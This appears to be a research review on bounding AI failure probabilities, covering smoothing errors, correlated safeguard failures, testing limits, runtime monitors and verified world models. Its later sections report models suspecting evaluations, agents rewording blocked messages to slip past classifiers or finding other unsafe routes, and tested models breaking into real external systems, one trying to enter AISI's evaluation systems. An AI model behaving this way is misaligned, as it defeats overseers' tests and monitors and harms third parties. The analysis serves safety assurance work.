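ProbGuard normally uses Laplace smoothing to avoid assigning zero probability to events that never occur in the logs. The smoothing adds 1 to the count of every transition that the developer considers possible. The estimated probability of an unseen transition then depends on how often its starting state appears in the logs and how many transitions are possible from that state, but not on how likely the transition really is. If a state has four possible successors and appears 184 times, a successor that never followed it gets a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5%, even if its real probability is one in a million or zero.

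Small errors of this kind add up along a path. There is a 72% chance that none of 30 logged runs of the escalation chain gets above level 2. Suppose the runs step up from level 1 three times and down 30 times, and always step back down from level 2. The observed frequencies then give a failure probability of zero. With smoothing, the upward probability becomes 4/35 at level 1, 1/5 at level 2 and 1/2 at each of the four unvisited levels. The gambler's-ruin calculation then gives a failure probability of 0.6%, which is about 3,700 times too high.

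The smoothed figure is not a safe upper bound, even though it is much too high here. If every run that reached level 3 went on to catastrophe, the true failure probability would be 1.1%, and these 30 logs would be just as likely. The logs contain no information about what happens above level 2, so the estimate comes entirely from the smoothing rule.

For self-driving cars, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues drop the smoothing. The car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time, so with smoothing their strongest guarantee would require an impractically large number of runs. Using plain frequencies reduces this to between 185 and 1,016 runs for ε = 0.1, but it again treats unseen transitions as impossible.

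### Bounds without independence

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does not need a model of the agent's choices. It intercepts each tool call before it runs and uses the calls made so far to calculate an upper bound on the probability that this one would break a security rule. The uncertainty comes from the tools. For example, a classifier can overlook personal data, and a redaction program can fail to remove it. Tests can give a one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound on each tool's failure rate, but they rarely show how the failures of different tools depend on each other.

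Suppose two safeguards each fail with probability 1%, and write b for the unknown probability that both fail. Each fails alone with probability 0.01 − b, so the probability that at least one fails is

2 · (0.01 − b) + b = 0.02 − b.

Since no probability can be negative, b lies between 0 and 0.01. The worst cases follow directly:

| Event | If the failures are independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
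| At least one safeguard fails | 1.99% | 2%, if they never fail together |
| Both safeguards fail | 0.01% | 1%, if they always fail together |

Assuming that two failures are independent makes almost no difference to the estimated risk when either one alone is enough for harm, but it can make the risk look 100 times smaller than it is when harm requires both. If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time and are independent, the probability that all three fail is one in a million. If we don't know how they depend on each other, we can only be sure that it is at most 1%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs the same redaction tool twice on a file. If the tool misses a name the first time, it will miss it again, so the second run doesn't reduce the risk.

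A linear program computes the worst-case probability, with the probabilities of all combinations of events as its unknowns. In the paper's main example, an agent redacts file A, combines it with file B and emails the result to an outsider. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B is sensitive with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. Sensitive data leaks if A is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if B is sensitive. The first case has probability at most 0.1, because it requires the redaction to fail. In the worst case, it never coincides with B being sensitive, so the total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the events were assumed independent, the result would be 0.272, and a monitor that blocks at 0.3 would let the email through.

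With n uncertain or derived facts there are 2ⁿ combinations, so 40 facts would need about a trillion unknowns. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore keep only the probabilities of single facts and of pairs, and require these to satisfy conditions that hold for any real probability distribution. Some sets of numbers meet the conditions without matching any real distribution, so the program searches a larger space than it needs to. As with abstraction, the resulting maximum can be too high but never too low. The proof covers the exact maximum, which a numerical solver only approximates. The approximation error hardly matters for a threshold of 0.2, but it could matter for a threshold of one in a million.

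Tests of the monitor covered 197 sequences of shell commands and 377 logged agent runs, with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The monitor blocked everything that the full linear program would have blocked and very little else, and took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per case on average. A sampling method that assumed independence missed 30% to 40% of the shell sequences that the full program would have blocked. The comparison is a fair test of the algorithm, but it left out cases too large for the full program. It also used random numbers for the tools' failure probabilities, so it doesn't show how often real data would leak.

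The bound also becomes loose as runs get longer. If any one of 100 tool failures could cause harm and each has a probability of 1%, the worst-case bound is 100%, compared with 63% under independence. If each failure had a probability of one in a billion, the bound for 1,000 of them would still be one in a million. But by the 3/n rule, proving that a single tool fails so rarely would take 3 billion tests without a failure.

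Someone also has to describe what each tool does to sensitive data. This is easy for a command that copies a file, but agents often write and run their own scripts, which nobody can describe in advance. The failure rates must also hold for the inputs the tool actually receives. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot influence these rates, but a classifier that overlooks 1% of ordinary sensitive documents could overlook every document an attacker has written to deceive it.

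Even without an attacker, blocking can change which inputs come next. If the agent keeps rewording a blocked message until the classifier gives it a low score, the classifier is more likely to be wrong about the final message than about a random one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes a related problem in agents that carry out transactions. In one study, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

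## Whether a small bound holds for the deployed system

A bound on the failure probability applies to whatever the analyst checked, such as a written model, a simulator or a set of prompts, and the deployed system can differ from all of these. Sceptics also point out that nobody can confirm a very small bound by watching the deployed system, because that would take too long.

### How long a test would have to run

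The problem is familiar from aviation, where the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall that requirements of this kind prompted the 1993 paper.

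Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a test would take. If a flight computer fails with probability one in a billion during a ten-hour mission, its average time to failure is ten billion hours. A tester would wait 1.14 million years on average for a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

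A test without failures is hardly more informative. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then watches the system run for t₀ hours without a failure. If the rate is constant, the assessor's probability that the system will survive another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the assessor should give only even odds on another 1,000. The same formula applies to runs. After 1,000 safe runs of the escalation chain, an assessor would give even odds that the next 1,000 are all safe, although the true chance is 99.8%. To be 99% sure that the next billion runs are all safe, the assessor would first have to see 99 billion safe runs.

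Strong prior knowledge can make up for a short test, but then nearly all the confidence in the result comes from that knowledge. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. The assessor essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

Highly reliable systems exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence for their reliability came from operating many copies for years, and evidence of that kind comes too late for deciding whether to deploy a system.

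How far this argument applies to AI policies depends on the limit and on how long each run takes. Suppose an AI agent's task takes an hour. Showing that its failure probability is at most one in a million takes 3 million runs without a failure, which 10,000 copies of the agent could finish in under two weeks. This would be expensive but possible, because software is much easier to copy than a flight computer. For a limit of one in a hundred billion, the same 10,000 copies would need about 3,400 years. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to a failure at their strict limit is only 16 days of testing.

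Engineers hoped to avoid such long tests by combining several programs. If three programs vote and each fails independently on one input in a million, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programs written by different teams tend to fail on the same ones. An AI policy and an AI monitor with similar training could well have the same problem.

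A test can also miss the dependence. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. A tester who took this as proof of independence would calculate a failure probability more than 300 times too low.

### When the argument itself is wrong

If testing can't confirm the bound, we have to rely on the argument behind it, which may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were writing about risks such as accidents in particle physics, but their reasoning applies to any very small probability. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

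P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

The analyst has calculated only P(X | A), the probability of failure if the model is correct, which is 1.67 in a million for the escalation chain. Suppose there is a 0.001 chance that the model is wrong, and that failure then has probability 0.01. This adds 10 in a million, for a total of 11.7 in a million. If the designers add three more levels to the chain, the calculated probability falls to 2.3 in a billion, but the total is still just over 10 in a million.

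Mistakes in scientific arguments are common enough that 0.001 looks optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found errors, mostly in rounding and copying, in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

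Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into three kinds. The theory may be inadequate, the model may apply the theory badly, or the calculation may be wrong. If calculation errors are independent of the other two, then

P(A) = P(theory adequate) · P(model adequate | theory adequate) · P(calculation correct).

Certificates and verified model checkers protect only against errors in the calculation. Suppose the theory is adequate, the model is inadequate with probability 0.01 and the calculation is wrong with probability 0.001. The argument then fails with probability 1.1%, and a perfect model checker would reduce this only to 1.0%. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about proofs, which apply to a formal description of the system and its environment rather than to the system in the real world.

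A mistake could make the true risk either lower or higher than the calculated one, but a probability of one in a million can rise much further than it can fall. Ord and colleagues also argue that a bound can be good enough even though no argument is ever certain, because a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If two independent arguments each fail with probability 0.001, both fail with probability one in a million. Two tools that use the same model of the environment would not be independent in this way, because they would share any mistake in it.

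The formula's weak point is that both numbers in its second term are guesses. If a typical modelling mistake only doubles the failure probability, a 0.001 chance of a mistake has a negligible effect. But the guess of 0.01 assumes a mistake that makes catastrophe about 6,000 times more likely, so we need to ask what kind of mistake could have that effect.

### Small errors in the probabilities

In the escalation chain, a run needs at least six upward moves to reach the catastrophe, so a modest error in the probability of moving up has a large effect on the calculated probability of catastrophe.

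| True upward probability | Failure probability (in a million) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 1.67 |
| 0.11 | 3.12 |
| 0.15 | 24.9 |
| 0.20 | 183 |

A 1% error in the upward probability changes the probability of reaching the catastrophic state by about 6.5%. Increasing the upward probability from 0.10 to 0.15 makes that state about 15 times more likely to be reached. The probability of reaching it stays within a limit of 2 in a million only if the upward probability is below about 0.1027.

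That requirement is demanding but can be met. If every level has the same upward probability, about 47,000 observed steps are enough to measure it to within 0.0027 with 95% confidence. The measurement is harder if the probability varies. Suppose it is 0.05 in half of all deployments and 0.15 in the other half. An analyst who pools the data would measure 0.10 and calculate a failure probability of 1.67 in a million, but the average across deployments is 12.4 in a million, more than seven times higher.

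Self-driving cars face this difficulty because they operate in many different conditions. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) model a drive as movement among eight situations, defined by whether the car is on open road or at an intersection, going fast or slowly, and braking or not. They estimated the transition rates from recordings of human drivers, so a car that drives differently would need new rates. The rate of starting to brake at speed at an intersection comes from only two observations. The estimate is 1,800 per hour, but an exact 95% interval runs from about 220 to 5,000. Popov and colleagues used a small dataset to illustrate the method and expect manufacturers to have much more.

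In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang built a chain that closely resembles the escalation chain. Its states are risk levels, defined by the distance between a robot and the nearest obstacle, and its worst state is a crash. They estimated the transition probabilities from simulated runs of a trained policy and checked how the results changed with the amount of sensor noise. Such a sensitivity analysis shows which assumptions matter. They used enough runs for the results to appear to converge, but they treated the observed frequencies as exact, so the calculated crash probability is an estimate rather than a bound.

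### Missing harms, attackers and updates

AI policies add sources of error that no measurement of transition probabilities would reveal.

The analyst may not have labelled all the harmful states. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot, which can start a fire by putting a metal bowl in a microwave. If nobody marked that situation as unsafe, a model checker counts it as safe. Suppose that real harm in the escalation chain begins at level 5 instead of level 7. The probability of harm is then 135 in a million, about 81 times the calculated value, even though every transition probability in the model is right.

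Attackers change the probabilities on purpose. Suppose a malicious user can move a run of the chain straight from level 1 to level 4, after which it fails with probability 0.00137. If only one user in a thousand does this, the average failure probability rises from 1.67 to about 3 in a million, yet an attacker who can keep trying will cause a catastrophe after about 730 attempts on average. An average over ordinary users is therefore a poor measure of the risk from a determined attacker. The analyst can get a safe bound by treating the attacker's moves as choices in an MDP and calculating the highest failure probability over all of them. This bound covers any strategy that uses the listed moves, but not strategies that use moves nobody thought of.

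Developers also update policies after the check. An exact bound for the old policy does not carry over to the new one, even if the environment stays the same, because the update changes the induced Markov chain. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the same problem for software repairs, which can introduce new faults. A record of past successes gives only limited assurance. If a development process has succeeded n times out of n, an assessor with no other knowledge should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 50 safe updates, that assessor should still assign about a 2% chance to the next one being unsafe.

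### Models that suspect a test

A language model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

This does not show that the model behaved better because of the suspicion. Suppose a model did, and that the upward probability in its escalation chain is 0.10 when it suspects a test and 0.15 when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, its failure probability in the test is 2.6 in a million. If it never suspects a test in deployment, its failure probability there is 24.9 in a million, almost ten times higher. More test runs would only make the estimate of 2.6 in a million more precise. The testers could discard every run in which the model mentioned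 a test, but they would need 25 times as many runs, and the model might suspect a test without mentioning it.

A test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

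AISI had similar problems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which agents had internet access and, in a small number of runs, used it to act against real systems. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began to monitor tests as they run. In another case, AISI accidentally set up a cyber test that was impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

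These incidents show that behaviour in a test may not match behaviour in deployment, and that the test environment may not be the closed system the tester assumes. A model of Anthropic's sandbox written from its intended design would have had no transition to the internet, so exact model checking would have given a probability of zero for an event that happened four times.

### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

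When transition probabilities are uncertain, the usual approach is to use an interval MDP, which gives each probability a range, and calculate the worst case. For the escalation chain, this method gave a bound of 3.1 in a million with the model learned from 42,000 observed steps. If we know only that the upward probability lies between 0.05 and 0.15, the bound is 24.9 in a million.

Probability ranges do not help with a transition that is missing from the model, such as the hidden jump. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses interval MDPs in which every transition either has a positive lower limit on its probability or is impossible, so a transition that may not exist must still be given a positive lower limit or ruled out.

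Suppose each step from levels 1 to 6 has a probability of at most q of such a jump straight to the catastrophe. A run lasts 1.25 steps on average, so the jumps add at most about 1.25 · q to the failure probability. To keep the total below 2 in a million, q has to be below 0.26 in a million. By the 3/n rule, showing this by observation takes more than 11 million steps without a jump, compared with 47,000 steps to measure the upward probability. A learned model therefore needs far less data than plain testing only if we already know that there are no such jumps.

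### When the camera misses the obstacle

Cleaveland and colleagues apply interval models to a part of the system for which nobody can write down probabilities from first principles. A car approaches an obstacle, and its emergency brake acts only if an object detector, a large neural network, finds the obstacle in the camera image. The method has three steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, for example 5 metres wide.
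2. For each bin, count how often the detector finds the obstacle and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection probability.
3. Widen each interval, because the detector may work better at one end of the bin than at the other.

As in models learned from runs, the permitted chance of error is divided among the intervals. With 42 bins, an overall confidence of 95% requires about 99.88% for each interval. The third step fits a smooth curve to the detection probability over the whole range of distances and widens each interval by the curve's change across its bin.

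Wider bins contain more images, which narrows the interval from counting, but the detection probability varies more within them. The final intervals go into an interval MDP of the car and its brakes, from which PRISM calculates bounds on the probability of a collision.

In a driving simulator, the car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. It crashed in 330 of 500 runs, so the 95% interval for the crash probability was 62% to 70%. The method's bounds contained this whole interval for every bin width tested. Using the observed frequencies without confidence intervals gave results that never contained it. Without the third step, the results were right only for narrow bins.

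Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the bounds hold with the stated confidence if the fitted curve changes at least as much across each bin as the true detection probability does. They report that this condition largely held in their tests, but they do not prove it. A sudden drop in detection at one distance, such as where a reflection hides the obstacle, could violate the condition.

The method has also not been tried on rare failures, which would be much harder. The data came from 500 runs with 181,000 images, or about 4,300 images per bin. Even if the detector had never missed the obstacle in a bin, the upper limit on its chance of missing there would be about 0.17% per image.

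Small collision probabilities would also depend on how strongly the detector's misses are correlated over time. Suppose the detector misses the obstacle in 10% of images and the car crashes only after ten misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of a crash is one in ten billion. If low sun causes them all and lasts for the whole approach, the probability is 10%. A correct interval for every bin does not show which case is closer to the truth.

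### Adding a short test to a model

Conservative Bayesian inference combines an argument that may be mistaken with a test of the system itself. The assessor needs to state only a confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, perhaps because a model checker has calculated that bound. The method assumes that the remaining belief, 1 − θ, is distributed in the worst possible way.

Suppose the argument is wrong and the true failure probability is ε + q. A test of n runs without a failure is then less likely than it would be at ε, by a factor of at most e^(−nq). After such a test, the doubt adds at most

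(1 − θ)/θ · q · e^(−nq)

to the assessor's failure probability for the next run. This is small if q is small, because the mistake then does little harm. It is also small if q is large, because the test would probably have revealed the mistake. The worst case is q = 1/n, which gives

failure probability of the next run ≤ ε + (1 − θ)/(θ · e · n), where e ≈ 2.718.

The table shows how many safe runs would bring the second term down to one in a million.

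| Confidence in the argument, θ | Safe runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 368,000 |
| 0.9 | 41,000 |
| 0.99 | 3,700 |
| 0.999 | 370 |

This is a strong reply to Ord and colleagues. If there is a 0.001 chance that the argument is wrong, and nothing is known about the failure probability in that case, this doubt could contribute as much as 1,000 in a million to the overall failure probability. Observing 370 safe test runs reduces that contribution to one in a million, which brings the total for the escalation chain to 2.7 in a million. Testing alone would need about 1.1 million safe runs to support a bound that low.

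The calculation is only as good as θ, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that a strong prior belief needs a scientific foundation. An assessor whose confidence should have been 0.9 instead of 0.999 would need over 100 times as many runs. The test runs must also resemble those in deployment. If the model behaves better when a run looks like a test, or if attackers arrive only after release, the safe runs are not evidence against the worst case.

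The bound is also an average over the assessor's beliefs, which matters when many copies of a system are in use, because if the argument is wrong, it is wrong for every copy. If doubt about the argument adds one in a million to the failure probability of each run, that could mean independent failures averaging one per million runs, or a small chance that every copy fails far more often. The expected number of failures is the same, but the second case is much worse for anyone who can't stop the copies in time.

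A short test also adds little to the assessor's confidence that the failure probability is below a strict limit. In the worst case, the true probability is just above the limit, and a few hundred runs would hardly ever produce a failure. The method works for the average risk because a probability slightly over the limit adds little to that average.

### Checking assumptions while the system runs

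Another reply is to check the assumptions after deployment and stop the system if they fail. Littlewood and Strigini describe the basic calculation, which engineers call assumption coverage. If we count every violated assumption as a failure, then

failure probability ≤ P(X | assumptions hold) + P(assumptions violated).

This is safe but often too pessimistic. If the chance of a violation is 0.001, the bound for the escalation chain is about 1,002 in a million. If a monitor detects 99% of violations and switches to a safe fallback before any harm occurs, only the remaining 1% add to the bound, which falls to about 12 in a million.

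How well a monitor works depends on what has changed. Suppose the upward probability in the chain rises from 0.10 to 0.15 after deployment. A monitor could count upward and downward moves and apply Wald's sequential test, with at most a 0.1% chance of ever giving a false alarm. It would detect the change after about 560 steps, or roughly 400 runs. The chance of a catastrophe during those runs is about 1%. Without the monitor, that chance would keep growing for as long as the system ran.

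The same monitor would be useless against the hidden jump, because the ordinary moves don't change and the first sign of trouble is a catastrophe. Runtime checks can therefore detect changes in events that happen often, such as sensor errors, types of user request or near misses, but they can't confirm that an event which should never happen remains impossible.

A monitor is also more convincing if it is simple. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes the actual failure probability of a system from the probability that an assessor can justify from the evidence. The right architecture makes the second one easy to calculate. Suppose a complex policy would cause a catastrophe in one run in 1,000 unless a separate emergency stop prevents it. The stop is simple enough that it may have no faults at all, and the assessor puts the chance that it has one at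 0.001. A catastrophe requires the policy to fail and the stop to be faulty, so its probability is at most

0.001 · 0.001 = one in a million.

Here we multiply a failure rate by the chance that a design is faulty, so we don't have to assume that two imperfect programs fail on different inputs. But the assessor's doubts about the policy and the stop must still be independent, and they aren't if both designs rely on the same mistaken list of unsafe states.

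Some regulators have built this caution into their rules. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that barred claims of a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software. A plant that needed a lower risk had to add separate protection. The aviation guidelines of the time went further and set no numerical limit for software errors, because no available method could confirm one with enough confidence.

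### Provable probabilistic safety and guaranteed safe AI

Two research programmes aim at bounds for whole AI systems. He, Fan and colleagues call theirs provable probabilistic safety. They argue that proving a self-driving car or household robot safe in every possible situation is unrealistic, and that ordinary simulation can seriously underestimate the risk. They propose proving that a system's average failure probability is below a threshold, with each scenario weighted by how likely it is in the real world. Developers would then improve the system and lower the threshold step by step. The thresholds they mention range from one in a billion per flight hour for aircraft to one in 10,000 per item for robots that handle objects.

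He, Fan and colleagues use a probability distribution for conditions that don't react to the system, such as the weather, and assume the worst case within reasonable limits for those that do, such as people who try to defeat its safety measures. This addresses one of the problems with adversarial users, though they leave out attacks on hardware and software.

The difficulty is the distribution of real-world scenarios. They prefer statistical methods that sample from a learned distribution, because explicit models of the environment tend to give loose bounds. But a learned distribution has errors too. Let d be the largest difference between the simulated and the real probability of any event. Then

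real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + d.

For a limit of one in a million, d would have to be below one in a million, and no realistic amount of driving data could establish that for a whole distribution of traffic. The inequality can also be far too pessimistic. If the upward probability in the escalation chain is 0.10 in the simulator and 0.15 in reality, d is at least 0.05, so the bound is above 5%, while the real failure probability is 25 in a million. A useful bound requires knowing more specifically how simulator errors affect failures. Without that knowledge, a proof about simulated scenarios has the same weakness as the simulations that He, Fan and colleagues criticise.

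Guaranteed safe AI relies more on explicit models. It combines a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of what counts as harm, and a verifier that proves a bound on the probability of harm. The policy can be arbitrarily complicated, provided the verifier can bound its behaviour. The approach also handles updates if the verifier checks every new version before release. A proof that covers every state in which the policy might act would hold even if the policy behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, because the proof would also cover the states without those signs.

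The world model and the specification can still contain the errors described above. Using ranges of probabilities can make the world model more cautious, and assuming worst-case users can cover the attacks listed in the model, but neither method can add a missing transition or label a harm that was overlooked. These errors are manageable for an emergency brake, where the physics is well understood and there are few ways to fail. There is no comparable world model for an agent that writes programs and deals with strangers over the internet, and nobody has shown how to build one accurate enough to support a bound of one in a million.
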